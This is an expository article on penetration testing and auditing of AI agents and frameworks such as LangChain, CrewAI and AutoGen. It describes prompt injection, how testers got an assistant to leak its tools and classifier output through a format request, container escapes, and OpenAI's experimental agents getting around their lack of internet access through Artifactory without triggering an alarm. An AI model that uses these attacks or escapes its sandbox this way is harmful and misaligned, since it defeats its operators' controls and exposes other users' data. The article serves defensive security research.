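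From there, the team opened a connection from the assistant's container to an outside server, which let them run commands in the container and upload more programs. The container could reach the company's internal resources, including cloud storage with copies of the other projects that used the assistant. Someone who could only file a bug report in one project might therefore have been able to read another project's private code.

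### IBM's test of an agent-building platform

The second product let customers of an AI service assemble chatbot agents from ready-made tools and publish them at a public address. Here the attacker was a user with ordinary access to the design page. The team concentrated on two features that ran code on the company's servers: a Python interpreter, and a tool builder in which users described a new tool and supplied its Python code.

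Both the agent and the tool builder allowed system commands. When the team asked the agent to write and run a program that would connect the server to an outside machine, the model warned that the code might be unsafe and then ran it. The tool builder had a debugging page where users could run their tool with any arguments without going through the model, so the developers' efforts to make the model cautious had no effect there.

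The container running this code did not restrict outgoing connections and placed only minimal limits on system calls. It also held certificates and the addresses of internal services, which could have helped an attacker go further. Files stayed in the container's storage after a session ended, so a user might find files left by an earlier user's agent.

The developers had imposed few restrictions because they saw the platform as a place to experiment, and they expected users to add safeguards before putting an agent into production. Users can limit what their own agents do, but only the company running the platform could have isolated its containers from one another or removed its certificates.

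### What the developers had assumed

After the tests, the IBM team asked the developers what protections they had relied on. The GitHub assistant's developers replied that a user who tagged an issue was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But a project owner can't meaningfully consent to instructions that GitHub doesn't display, or consent on behalf of all the other owners whose code is in the same storage.

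The developers had also trusted their lists of permitted and forbidden commands. The software checked for exact matches, and once a command matched the permitted list, it skipped the forbidden list. An attacker could therefore get a forbidden command past the check by attaching it to a permitted one.

Finally, they had assumed their existing cloud security was good enough, since it had protected other applications. Its monitoring raised no alarm during the attacks because the commands came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address. The agents' decisions weren't always logged either, which would have made it hard to work out why an agent had run a particular command.

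The tests by Eykholt and colleagues show that stricter coding standards and formal reviews, which the team says are typical of proprietary products, don't reliably prevent the flaws found in open-source frameworks. Two products are too few to show how common these mistakes are, and the team doesn't name the products or report how often its attacks failed. In February 2026 the team also examined the design of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and found many more layers of defence. But the main session still ran outside a sandbox by default, usually with all of the user's permissions.

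The results also bear on how much penetration testing has to change for agents. Swetambari argues that conventional testing is poorly suited to them, because their behavior varies between runs and scanners can't detect flaws in their reasoning. Eykholt and colleagues think that many agent vulnerabilities are old weaknesses in a new setting, and their tests mostly support this view. The testers often got in by writing text for a model, which they might not have tried in a conventional test. But the serious damage came from poor isolation, weak filters and secrets left on a server, all of which any experienced tester would have looked for.

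### From 130 refusals to a leak

In Quarkslab's exercise on the LangChain support assistant, the system prompt told the assistant not to discuss itself, and the testers' first 129 attempts to make it do so failed. They mixed a question about its internals into a legitimate request, disguised the question, gave the model a role to play, and added fake debugging output. They also tried false tool results and various tricks for extracting a system prompt.

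The first 129 attempts asked the assistant in various ways to reveal something about itself, and all of them failed. Quarkslab then asked an ordinary question and required the answer in a particular format. This approach failed on attempt 130 but produced the first leak on attempt 131.

The assistant answered customers' questions in prose, but when a tester asked for the same answer as raw JSON, it returned the data it had used to produce the prose. Over the rest of the exercise, which took more than two hundred attempts in all, the testers obtained the names of its internal agents, its tools and the arguments it passed to them, the output of its safety classifier, and internal procedures written for support staff. They never got the system prompt. According to El Yadini, the assistant leaked this information because the rule in its system prompt covered questions but not answers, and a request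 for a format did not look like a question about the assistant.

A model can invent convincing internal data when asked for it, so testers need to confirm an apparent leak. Quarkslab used PyRIT to send series of prompts and hold longer conversations with the assistant. The testers then replayed the promising messages by hand in new sessions until they could reproduce the results reliably. After that, they needed only a short script to collect the knowledge base one subject at a time.

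The real client is confidential, so El Yadini demonstrates the attack publicly on a replica, a five-agent assistant with four tools for a fictional health insurer. The replica uses OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and is simpler than the original. It shows how the leak happens, but it can't show how often the attack would succeed against the client's assistant or a newer model.

### How many attempts are enough

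A conventional flaw usually gives the same result each time, so one failed attempt tells a tester a good deal. A model's replies vary, and an attack that fails once may work on the next try. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

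If an attack works 5% of the time, a single attempt will fail 19 times out of 20. With 59 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. Testing each of the phone company's 12 paths that thoroughly would take 12 × 59 = 708 attempts, and the 36 paths through two different tools would take another 2,124. That is far too many to do by hand, which is the best reason to use toolkits such as PyRIT.

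A tester can use the same formula to estimate an upper limit on an attack's success rate after a run of failures. If Quarkslab's first 130 attempts, all of which failed, had been independent tries at the same attack, the tester would set (1 − p)¹³⁰ equal to 0.05 and solve for p, which gives a limit of about 2.3%. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one success in 130 attempts would have been more than 95%.

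A report written at that point could have stated, with 95% confidence, that the attack worked less than 2.3% of the time. But such a bound applies only to attacks like the ones the testers tried. Here those were direct questions about the assistant, so the figure would have been badly misleading about the assistant's security. Quarkslab's next attempt worked because it used a different kind of request, and the earlier failures gave almost no information about that kind.

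Testers must therefore divide their attempts between repeating one technique and trying others. With 120 attempts, they could establish that one technique works less than about 2.5% of the time, or that each of six techniques works less than about 14% of the time. The second plan sets a much looser limit on each technique's success rate but is more likely to find something like Quarkslab's change of format. A sensible approach is to try many techniques a few times each, then repeat any that produce an unusual response.

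Public collections of known attacks don't give testers enough variety. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes a model trained to attack other models, reports that the company's latest models already score near the maximum on commonly used robustness tests. A new model may pass such tests because its developer trained it on similar attacks, so passing is weak evidence that it will resist new ones.

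The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. In a single conversation, an early refusal can make the model more likely to refuse later attempts, which is one reason to replay attacks in new sessions. Sending an identical message 59 times tests only that wording. If the provider replaces the model halfway through the test, the results come from two different systems.

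### Assessing the damage, reporting and retesting

Once an attack works, the testers check what else it lets an attacker reach. In IBM's tests, the team gained control of the containers, then looked at what they could access from there and found the other projects' code and the leftover files. Testers normally stop when they have enough proof. To show that an agent can read every customer's invoices, they need to open only one invoice belonging to a second test account. Downloading thousands would just create a new privacy problem.

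The report then describes each finding in enough detail for the owner to reproduce it. An agent requires more detail than usual: the attacker's starting position, the input they used, the versions of the model and the framework, the number of attempts and successes, the tool calls in the logs, and the effect on other systems. "The agent issued an unauthorised refund in 4 of 20 new sessions" is more useful than "the agent is vulnerable to prompt injection", because the owner can see what went wrong and compare the figure with later results.

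After the owner fixes the vulnerabilities, the testers repeat the attacks. Microsoft designed RAMPART partly for this stage. Developers can use it to turn each finding into a permanent test that runs whenever they change the agent. Microsoft also recommends trying variants of the original attack, because a fix may block only the exact wording in the report.

RAMPART lets a team run the same test several times and set a passing mark. Microsoft's example requires the agent to behave safely in at least 80% of runs. That mark may be acceptable when a successful attack causes only a minor annoyance, but it is far too low for a refund tool. If an attack succeeds in 20% of attempts, someone who can try it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one refund. An agent can also pass a short test without meeting the standard. If it behaves safely only 70% of the time, it still has about a 38%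 chance of passing a ten-run test that requires eight safe runs.

The number of repeats needed in a retest depends on how often the attack worked before. If it succeeded in 20% of attempts, 14 failures in a row would be fairly good evidence of an improvement, because an unrepaired agent would produce that result less than 5% of the time. For an attack that succeeded in 5% of attempts, the testers would need 59 failures in a row for equally strong evidence. Even then, the success rate would only probably have fallen, and it might still be well above zero.

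Some repairs are much easier to verify than others. If the phone company rewrites the system prompt to discourage improper refunds, the testers have to repeat the attack many times, and again whenever the company changes the model. If the company instead adds a rule to the refund tool that rejects any payment larger than the original purchase, the testers can call the tool directly with a few amounts above and below the limit, because the rule works the same way every time, whatever an attack makes the model request.

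## How auditors and automated tools find flaws in framework code

Unlike a penetration tester, someone auditing LangChain or CrewAI doesn't know which tools, keys and users an application will have. But a flaw in one framework function may affect every application that calls it. In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) searched GitHub for six vulnerable functions from LangChain and two similar frameworks, LlamaIndex and PandasAI, and found 453 repositories.

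That count leaves out private code but includes projects where outsiders can't reach the function. An audit can show that a function is unsafe, but usually not what an attacker would gain by exploiting it on a particular server.

### Following data from a source to a sink

Auditors often work by tracing data from a source, where untrusted data enters a program, to a sink, where it can do harm. Suppose the phone company's agent uses this function to show customers a product manual:

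```python
def show_manual(question):
    reply = ask_model(question)
    filename = reply["manual"]
    with open("manuals/" + filename) as file:
        return file.read()
```

The source is `question`, because a customer writes it. The sink is `open`, because opening the wrong file could reveal a password. To see whether the two connect, the auditor marks the customer's text as untrusted, or "tainted", and follows it through the function:

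1. `question` is tainted because it comes from the customer.
2. `reply` is tainted because the customer's text can influence what the model returns.
3. `filename` is tainted because it comes from `reply`.
4. The path that goes to `open` is tainted because putting a folder name in front of `filename` doesn't stop it from leading back out of that folder.

The customer can therefore influence which file the program opens, which makes this a path traversal flaw.

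Conventional analysis tools can miss the second step. They normally trace data by reading the code of each function it passes through, but no code shows how a model's reply depends on the question. Unless someone configures the tools to treat model replies as untrusted, they stop tracing the data at `ask_model` and report nothing.

The developer could fix the function by normalising and checking the path before opening the file. An analysis tool has to recognise such a check, or it will keep reporting a flaw that no longer exists. The check protects only this sink, because a file name that is safe to open could still be dangerous in a shell command.

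Real frameworks are harder to analyse because the model usually chooses the tool as well as its arguments. The framework might keep its tools in a list, look up the one the model named, and call that tool's `run` function. This is an indirect call, meaning that the line of code doesn't show which function will run, because that depends on the model's reply. A program that only reads the code may fail to connect the customer's question to the tool that opens files.

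### Check Point's year-long audit

Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal presented Check Point's audit of agent frameworks at Black Hat on August 5, 2026, after about a year of work. Tal told Nexus Podcast that they had seen plenty of research on manipulating models and misusing particular tools, but very little on the frameworks that agents are built on. A flaw in a framework could affect agents regardless of which tools their developers had installed, so the pair called their talk "No Tools Required".

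Auditors studied how LangChain saves an agent's memory and tool calls, and how it rebuilds those objects when it loads them. This is a good place to look for flaws because outsiders influence much of what an agent saves, and LangChain turns that data back into working parts of the program. Document parsers, such as the one behind CrewAI's PDF flaw, are worth examining for similar reasons.

Most of the flaws Check Point's audit found were of long-known types. They included unsafe deserialization in several frameworks, along with request forgery, path traversal and memory corruption, which Callahan (2026), in *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework*, calls "classics". Tal was surprised, because programmers have known how to deal with such flaws for about 20 years. Tal's explanation is that developers are building agent frameworks faster than anyone can secure them, whereas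 web browsers had three decades of scrutiny.

Tal's further claim that a framework flaw affects every agent, with no preconditions, is too strong for the flaws with public advisories. LangGrinch and the LangGraph chain worked only under particular conditions, and the PDF flaw in CrewAI could reach only agents that read strangers' PDFs. However, an attacker often didn't need the developer to have installed a dangerous tool.

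### Eleven vulnerabilities, 12 CVEs or 21 reports

Accounts of the audit give different totals and list different frameworks. According to morphic, The Register reported 11 vulnerabilities in six frameworks: LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's ADK. Tal spoke of 21 reported findings and 12 CVEs. Tal's list omitted AutoGen and added Code Mode, a Cloudflare product that runs JavaScript written by a model. Forkast (2026) names only LangChain, CrewAI, AutoGen and Semantic Kernel.

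The totals probably differ because the 11 vulnerabilities are those the press linked to the framework talk, while Tal's 21 reports cover the whole research project, including work on Cloudflare that was the subject of a separate talk. The pair began with Code Mode and found a way to break the isolation between customers in Workers, the system it runs on. According to Tal, they could read the secrets of any customer running code there. Cloudflare rated two of the findings critical and paid for them, but assigned no CVEs.

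The number of CVEs also doesn't always match the number of vulnerabilities. Microsoft didn't assign a CVE to the checkpoint flaw in Agent Framework, but CrewAI's unsafe fallback from Docker received two. *Black Hat 2026* refers to "eleven agent framework CVEs" in its title but lists only three by number. The advisories described earlier connect Porat with eight CVEs: one in LangChain, three in LangGraph and four in CrewAI. Tal didn't identify the other four in the interview, so readers can check the eight much more easily than the 12 or the 21.

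The differences between the lists of frameworks are harder to explain. Microsoft built Agent Framework from AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, so some writers may have attributed flaws in related code to the older products.

Auditors don't need a large team to find flaws like these. Christopher Lusk was fairly new to security research when auditing the nine frameworks covered in *What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks*. For each security check in the code, Lusk asked whether every other route to the same data had the same check, then sent requests directly to the server to see whether it accepted input that the visual editor would block. Lusk also read the projects' security fixes and looked for the same mistakes elsewhere, which led to two of the OpenClaw findings. At the time of writing, developers had patched six of the 18 reported flaws and closed two reports as disputed or intended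 behavior.

A clean audit, like Lusk's of CrewAI, is weaker evidence than a confirmed flaw, because it depends on where the auditor looked.

### LLMSmith and the search for call chains

Liu, Deng and colleagues built LLMSmith, an early tool for automating this kind of search. Their preliminary results, which covered 13 flaws in six frameworks, appeared in the 2023 survey mentioned earlier. The 2024 version covers 20 flaws in 11 frameworks.

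LLMSmith traces calls backwards from sinks, the functions an attacker could use to run code. It searches a framework's files for `exec`, `eval` and a function that starts other programs, then finds their callers, the callers of those functions, and so on until it reaches a function that developers use directly. This produces a call chain, such as the one from LangChain's ready-made agent for analysing tables down to `exec`. LLMSmith doesn't check whether an attacker's data can pass through the whole chain, so the researchers did that by hand.

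This shortcut let LLMSmith extract 51 chains from the 11 frameworks in about 44 seconds. PyCG, an existing tool that is designed to map each framework in full, found 13. It produced nothing for LangChain, which had over 1,600 Python files, even after running for more than a day.

The paper gives two false positive rates because it measures two kinds of error. LLMSmith traced the calls incorrectly in one of the 51 chains (2.0%). Attackers couldn't use seven of the 51 (13.7%) to run arbitrary code, for example because they couldn't control the data that reached the sink. LLMSmith also missed two of the eight indirect calls the researchers identified.

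Of the 20 flaws, 19 allowed remote code execution and one allowed reading and writing files. Developers confirmed 17. One flaw, in the Langflow function that checks custom code, received a 2023 CVE number. Attackers exploited the same function in 2025 through CVE-2025-3248. Researchers had identified the function as dangerous well before that vulnerability entered the KEV catalog.

The researchers then tested the 51 live applications. They asked each one for a simple sum, then for results that a model was unlikely to produce without running code, such as the hash of a random string (a fixed-length value computed from the string). If the application answered correctly, they tried a harmless system command, then tested whether the server could connect to the internet and whether they could take control of it.

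Seventeen attacks succeeded, one of them through SQL injection, and gave full control of 14 servers. Of the 51 applications, 13 didn't work properly and another ten couldn't run code, so the success rate among the remaining 28 was 61%.

Attacks succeeded against 14 of the 24 applications with public source code, but only 3 of the 27 others. The researchers attribute this difference to the attackers' ability to read the code, but how they chose the applications also matters. They chose the first group because its code called a vulnerable function, and the second mostly because its descriptions contained certain keywords. Nine applications in the second group couldn't run code at all, compared with one in the first.

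### AgentFuzz and prompts written to reach a sink

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2025) presents AgentFuzz, a fuzzer that tests whether an attacker can reach a sink. Agents take requests in ordinary language, so random characters would rarely lead one to a particular tool. AgentFuzz has a model write the requests instead.

Applied to the function that opens manuals, it would work like this:

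1. AgentFuzz finds `open` in the code and traces the calls backwards to `show_manual`.
2. A model infers from the function's name what it probably does and writes a suitable request, such as "Show me the manual for my phone".
3. AgentFuzz sends the request to the agent and records which functions run.
4. If the agent picks the wrong tool, a model rewrites the request. If the agent picks the right tool but the code rejects the argument, perhaps because the file name has to end in ".txt", AgentFuzz works out a value that would pass and puts it in the request.
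5. When a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test value and checks whether it arrives there.

AgentFuzz can't try every variation, so it scores the requests and continues with the best one. The score is

0.5 × S + 0.5 × D − P.

S is a model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions that ran match those leading to the sink. D is 1 divided by the number of steps that remained before the sink. P is a penalty of 0.2 for each time AgentFuzz has selected the request, plus 0.1 for each time it has selected that call chain. A new request with a rating of 8 that stops four steps short of the sink scores 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 4.125. After AgentFuzz has selected both the request and its chain twice, the penalty is 0.6 and the score falls to 3.525.

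With these weights, the model's rating can add up to 5 points, but the distance adds at most 0.5 to a request that is at least one step away. The score therefore depends almost entirely on whether the request means the right thing.

The researchers tested AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents, including Langflow and AutoGPT, with GPT-4o as the model. It examined 828 places where the code called a sink and found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of the agents. The researchers confirmed by hand that all 34 were exploitable. In 14 cases they first had to get past the model's refusals or instructions, and in five they had to escape restrictions on Python. The paper reports 23 CVEs in its abstract but 27 in its body. AgentFuzz took about two hours on average to find each vulnerability, and model fees were at most $6.90 per agent.

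They also ran LLMSmith and several reduced versions of AgentFuzz on the same agents:

| Tool or version | Real vulnerabilities found | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | 10 | 332 |
| AgentFuzz, starting from standard attack prompts | 19 | 0 |
| AgentFuzz, without revising its requests | 25 | 0 |
| AgentFuzz, choosing requests at random | 26 | 0 |
| AgentFuzz, choosing requests by distance alone | 27 | 0 |
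| Complete AgentFuzz | 34 | 0 |

Choosing by distance alone found only one more vulnerability than choosing at random. This fits distance's small weight in the score and suggests that the number of steps left in the code poorly predicts which request will work.

LLMSmith did far worse here than in its own paper, where only seven of 51 chains were false positives. It often matched functions by name and so connected unrelated ones. It also overlooked checks that developers had added and reported sinks whose input no user could control. The comparison is somewhat unfair because LLMSmith's creators always meant to review its output by hand. Of the 25 vulnerabilities it missed, 16 involved sinks that weren't on its short list, a weakness that would have been easy to fix.

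AgentFuzz produced no false positives because, in its final step, it reports a vulnerability only when the test value reaches the sink. It is less clear how many vulnerabilities it misses. The paper gives a recall of 97% (34 of 35), but the list of known vulnerabilities contained few that the two tools hadn't found themselves. The researchers also reviewed 83 randomly chosen sink calls that AgentFuzz had classified as safe, and one was vulnerable. If that rate held for the other calls, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten vulnerabilities, and its recall would be near 78%. That estimate is based on a single case, so the true number missed could be anywhere from one to about 50.

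In the case AgentFuzz missed, the agent stored the attacker's text during one request and passed it to the sink during the next. AgentFuzz tests one request at a time, so it couldn't detect the connection. Checkpoint flaws can work the same way, as the one in Microsoft Agent Framework did. Auditors therefore have good reason to read the code that saves and loads state, even if they also use a fuzzer.

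*Autonomy Comes with Costs* applies the same approach to denial-of-service attacks that make an agent unavailable by getting it to use up its resources. Its tool, AgentDoS, found 36 new vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 open-source agents.

### What AI systems can find in late 2026

LLMSmith and AgentFuzz used models for limited jobs, such as suggesting keywords or wording a request. Newer systems can also choose what to investigate and what to try next. Shahriar and colleagues note that in 2024 a simple agent could exploit 87% of a set of recently published CVEs, but exploiting a known flaw is a different task from finding a new one.

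AI systems can now do both. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a team of agents that selects suspicious places in the code, then uses a fuzzer to check them. The agents found 36 of 40 vulnerabilities in a benchmark and 41 previously unknown ones in 19 open-source projects. These projects were already part of OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service, so conventional fuzzing had a chance to find those flaws first. Shahriar and colleagues describe ARTEMIS, a multi-agent system that outperformed most human professionals in a test on a live company network.

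OpenAI's experimental agents have found new flaws in systems outside a benchmark, according to Forrester's (2026) summary of OpenAI's account at Black Hat. The agents had difficult, sometimes impossible tasks and no direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, a package manager that did. They exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in it, used stolen credentials and achieved remote code execution. Investigators later discovered that the agents had also found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and no alarm went off.

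Attackers use such systems too. Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that Google has seen state-linked groups and criminals adopt generative AI, including multi-agent frameworks that speed up intrusions.

Results from earlier in 2026 look much weaker. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li et al., 2026) compared 13 open-source frameworks for automated penetration testing with two general coding agents. The target applications contained hidden strings, called flags, that a tester could obtain only by breaking in. Eight of the 13 frameworks reported at least one flag that wasn't real. On tasks that required combining several vulnerabilities, only 16.67% of attempts completed the chain. On tasks based on known CVEs, about 57% of attempts identified the right CVE but failed to produce a working attack.

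Those success rates are now mostly of historical interest, because the main tests used DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2, which is far behind the leading models of late 2026. They were also black-box tests, so they don't show how well a system can audit a framework when it can read the source code. The findings about design may stay relevant for longer. The two coding agents, with only simple instructions, outscored most of the specialised frameworks. When the researchers removed the databases of security knowledge from six frameworks, three improved markedly, because irrelevant entries had led the agents to try the wrong attacks.

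A long audit can also fail because the model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and the evidence from earlier stages no longer fits. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe a scan in which this happened to their own testing platform, which then reported on files it had never opened. In their example, the limit is 200,000 tokens, the fixed instructions take up 12,000, and each stage of the test adds 28,000, so there is room for (200,000 − 12,000) ÷ 28,000 ≈ 6.7 stages. If a separate agent handles each stage and passes on a summary of 1,500 tokens, there is room for about 125. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and a summary can leave out an important detail.

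Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms, because most suspicious code is harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 suspicious places in a framework are real vulnerabilities, and a model flags 90% of the real ones and 10% of the others. It will flag 90 vulnerabilities and 990 harmless places, so only about 8% of its reports will be right. A second check with the same accuracy and independent errors would leave 81 vulnerabilities and 99 false alarms, so 45% of the remaining reports would be right. Noumi and colleagues show that this benefit disappears when both checks make the same mistakes, which could easily happen if one model reviews its own work. Running the code, as AgentFuzz and FuzzingBrain V2 do, is a better second check because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

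### Whether maintainers can keep up

Tal agrees that AI models can find and fix vulnerabilities very quickly. But a project's maintainers, the people who decide what goes into its code, have to set up a process for this and give it a lot of attention. Tal expects this to take one to three years in most important codebases and had seen such a process in almost none of the ones Check Point audited.

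Some evidence suggests that repairs can already be fast. Maintainers confirmed 26 of the 41 vulnerabilities that FuzzingBrain V2 reported and had fixed 23 of them when the paper appeared. OpenClaw's maintainers patched three of Lusk's findings within hours. Tal says most of Check Point's findings were simple to fix because they were caused by a missing check or a wrong calculation.

The maintainers in these examples were responsive and received only a few well-documented reports, so the examples don't show how projects would handle dozens of reports each, many of them false. Someone still had to evaluate the 15 FuzzingBrain reports that maintainers hadn't confirmed.

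Patches written by a model often need further work. Forrester describes research by the security company 1Password in which only 26% of model-written patches fully fixed the vulnerability without changing the application's intended behavior. Another 20% stopped the attack but changed that behavior. More than half left the attack possible, introduced a new vulnerability, or did both. Forrester doesn't give a comparable figure for human programmers, whose patches also fail, as LangChain's repeated repairs to PALChain showed.

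Automated tests can catch some bad patches. If a fuzzer found the vulnerability, a maintainer can rerun the attack on the patched code, and ordinary tests can show whether the application still works. But these tests may miss a second route to the same sink, such as the redirects that got past CrewAI's first check on web addresses.

An incomplete patch can also help attackers, because a public fix shows them which mistake the developers made and where. Lusk found two vulnerabilities in OpenClaw by following up on such fixes by hand, and an AI system could do the same for every new release of a framework.

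## Whether the fault lies in the framework, the application or the model

A confirmed flaw in LangGraph or CrewAI proves that the framework has a defect. It doesn't prove that frameworks cause most of the harm agents do, although some people took that message from Check Point's audit. *Black Hat 2026* gives the headline finding of the talk as being that the bug is the agent framework itself, not prompt injection. Behind that slogan is an argument with three steps:

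1. Prompt injection will sometimes succeed, however good the model is.
2. When it succeeds, frameworks pass data that the attacker has shaped into code that trusts it.
3. A framework must therefore act as a security boundary and check what comes from the model before using it.

### Injection will sometimes succeed

The evidence for the first step is strong. The security writer Bruce Schneier said in August 2025 that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a month-long exercise against 50 agents running on models from ten laboratories. Attackers tried to make the agents break rules such as a limit on discounts or a ban on leaking company data, and they succeeded against every agent, whichever model it used.

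They also made more than two million attempts, or about 40,000 per agent. Even if only one attempt in 5,000 worked, they would have had a 98% chance of breaking all 50 agents. The result therefore shows what a patient crowd can do, but is little guide to how often a single attempt succeeds. morphic cites Narek Maloyan and Dmitry Namiot's January 2026 review of 78 studies, which found success rates above 85% against leading defences when attackers adapted to them.

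Newer models are harder to deceive. None of the 720 attempts in a test Anthropic commissioned succeeded, and Shahar Tal of Check Point told Nexus Podcast that some models' internal defences are now "quite reliable". But the argument holds even if attacks succeed only occasionally.

Attackers don't always need prompt injection. *You Don't Need Prompt Injection to Compromise Agentic Systems*, which Rebholz wrote for the vendor Evoke Security, describes two examples. Researchers at AppOmni found design flaws in ServiceNow, a platform for business software, that let someone without an account impersonate any user and run AI workflows. Researchers at XM Cyber found that default settings in Google's Vertex AI let users with few privileges take over more powerful accounts. Both flaws were in platforms that host agents, so they weaken the case for blaming models without strengthening the case against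 framework libraries.

### Model output in trusted code

The second step describes Semantic Kernel's hotel filter and LangGrinch well. In both, the framework treated values that an attacker could influence through the model as if the developer had written them. Microsoft concludes that the model "isn't the issue", because it was turning language into tool calls as intended, and places the vulnerability in how "the framework and tools trust the parsed data". Microsoft's explanation also places fault in the tools, many of which developers write themselves.

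*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 GitHub security advisories that involve language models and found no type of coding weakness specific to them. Code injection was the most common weakness, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization, with 22 each.

That finding is partly to be expected, because people write advisories about code, not about models that follow bad instructions, and classify them with CWE, a list drawn up largely for conventional software. The survey is good evidence about the kinds of mistake programmers make in code that uses models, but it can't show how often the model itself was at fault. It also covers more than agent frameworks, including a flaw in spacy-llm, a text-processing library.

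The step is also too narrow in one respect. OWASP's "improper output handling" category covers systems that pass a model's output to other components without enough checking, but morphic points out that the category doesn't cover everything Check Point found. In the LangGraph chain, the attacker's data came from an ordinary request to the application, so a framework that checked only the model's output would have missed it.

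### What a library can know

The third step doesn't follow from the first two as it stands. The first two show that something has to check the data before it does harm, but that could be the tool, the database account or the operating system. The operating system is also better placed than a framework to contain running code.

Framework makers also object that they can't know what their users expose. The same function for loading prompts may read only a company's own files in one application and strangers' uploads in another. LangChain can't distinguish the two cases, and a check that protects the second application may break the first.

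The objection holds only for checks that depend on details of the application. LangChain could escape the reserved key in LangGrinch without any information about the application, and LangGraph could protect the filter's keys without information about who was searching its checkpoints, because the safe behavior was the same for everyone. But no framework can enforce the phone company's rule that refunds can't exceed the price of the phone, or check which customer owns which invoice, unless the application supplies that information.

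Many decisions fall between these extremes. A framework can't determine which folder an agent should read, but it can require the developer to name one and block access to everything else. When a framework lacks this kind of information, it should often require the developer to supply it rather than allow everything. The drawback, as with LangGraph's strict mode, is that applications can break when developers haven't supplied it.

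The third step holds in a weaker form. A framework should be a boundary for data that its own code interprets, and should require developers to opt in before it does something dangerous on their behalf. It can't be the only boundary, and Tal doesn't claim it can. Tal advises companies to use several layers of defence and give agents as few permissions as possible.

### One assistant, two frameworks and nine attacks

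Before Check Point's audit, Unit 42, the research team of its rival Palo Alto Networks, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In 2025 the team built an investment assistant in both CrewAI and AutoGen, using the same instructions, models and tools. An orchestrator passed customers' requests to a news agent, which could search and read the web, or a stock agent, which could query a database of customers' portfolios, look up share prices and run Python.

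The team tried nine attacks on both versions:

| Attack | What made it possible |
|---|---|
| Learn which agents the assistant contains, read their instructions and list their tools (three attacks) | The instructions didn't forbid the agents to reveal these |
| Read a page on the internal network | The web reader could contact any address |
| Steal credential files | Someone had shared a folder containing them with the code interpreter's container |
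| Steal a cloud access token | The container could contact the cloud's metadata service |
| Read other users' transactions through SQL injection | The database tool put its input into a query unsafely |
| Open another user's transaction by giving its number | The database tool didn't check who owned the record |
| Leak a user's conversation through a malicious web page | The model obeyed the page, and the web reader could contact the attacker's site |

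Unit 42 concluded that most of the weaknesses were "largely framework-agnostic". They came from insecure design, bad settings and unsafe tools, and a developer could reproduce them in any framework. In the attack on another user's transaction, for example, the customer asks for a transaction by its number. That request looks normal, so a better model or a different framework would not detect a problem, and only an access check in the tool itself could stop the attack.

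But the experiment's design made this result likely. The team gave both versions the same tools, so any weakness in a tool would appear in both. The AutoGen version therefore used two of CrewAI's own tools, the search engine and the web reader. Unit 42 counted the web reader's unrestricted access as a tool problem, but in 2026 the CERT Coordination Center published a closely related weakness in CrewAI's search tools as a CrewAI vulnerability. The classification depends on whether the tools that come with a framework count as part of it. A developer who installs them from CrewAI can reasonably expect CrewAI to maintain them.

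Unit 42 also stated that neither framework is "inherently vulnerable", but its nine attacks can't establish that. The team attacked a finished assistant through its chat window and a web page. It didn't look for mistakes in how a framework saves state or parses PDFs, where Porat and Tal later found flaws.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Unit 42 showed that a developer can build an unsafe agent even when the framework has no flaw. Quarkslab's testers, who got a support assistant to leak its internal data, likewise didn't blame its framework, LangChain. The later advisories showed that a flawed framework can make a careful developer's agent unsafe. The companies also have different commercial interests. Palo Alto Networks sells filters that inspect an agent's inputs and outputs, and those are easier to sell if the problem is the same in every framework.

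### The Cal Poly Pomona comparison

In *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (December 2025), Viet Nguyen and Mohammad Husain of California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, extended Unit 42's approach to more models. They built a system of seven agents that imitates a university's student information service. They made one version in AutoGen and another in CrewAI, ran each with five models and tried 13 attacks on every combination, for a total of 130 cases.

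The AutoGen versions refused 34 of 65 requests (52.3%) and the CrewAI versions refused 20 of 65 (30.8%). The gap is 21.5 percentage points. For two independent samples of this size, its standard error is

√(0.523 × 0.477 ÷ 65 + 0.308 × 0.692 ÷ 65) ≈ 0.084.

The gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a rough 95% interval of about 5 to 38 points. Taken at face value, AutoGen was better, but the margin could be anywhere from slight to very large.

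The interval is only indicative, because the 130 cases are 13 scenarios, each repeated with five models in two frameworks, and so aren't independent trials. The researchers report only one result for each combination. With so few scenarios, choosing a different 13 could also have changed the result.

The full results give mixed evidence on whether AutoGen really refuses more attacks than CrewAI. In 51 of the 65 pairings of a model with an attack, both frameworks had the same outcome. In the other 14, only AutoGen refused, which is hard to explain by chance alone. However, six of those 14 involved one model, Grok 2. Without it, AutoGen refused 26 of 52 requests and CrewAI refused 18. The gap falls to about 15 percentage points, with an interval from −3 to 34, so it could be zero.

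Even if the difference is real, the frameworks may not be the cause, because the researchers worded 11 of the 13 requests differently for each one. Some requests also differed in content. In the fifth scenario, the researchers asked CrewAI's orchestrator to list its own tools, but asked AutoGen's to pass the question to the academic advising agent. On the two requests with identical wording, AutoGen refused five times out of ten and CrewAI three. The gap is similar in size, but ten cases per framework are far too few to confirm it.

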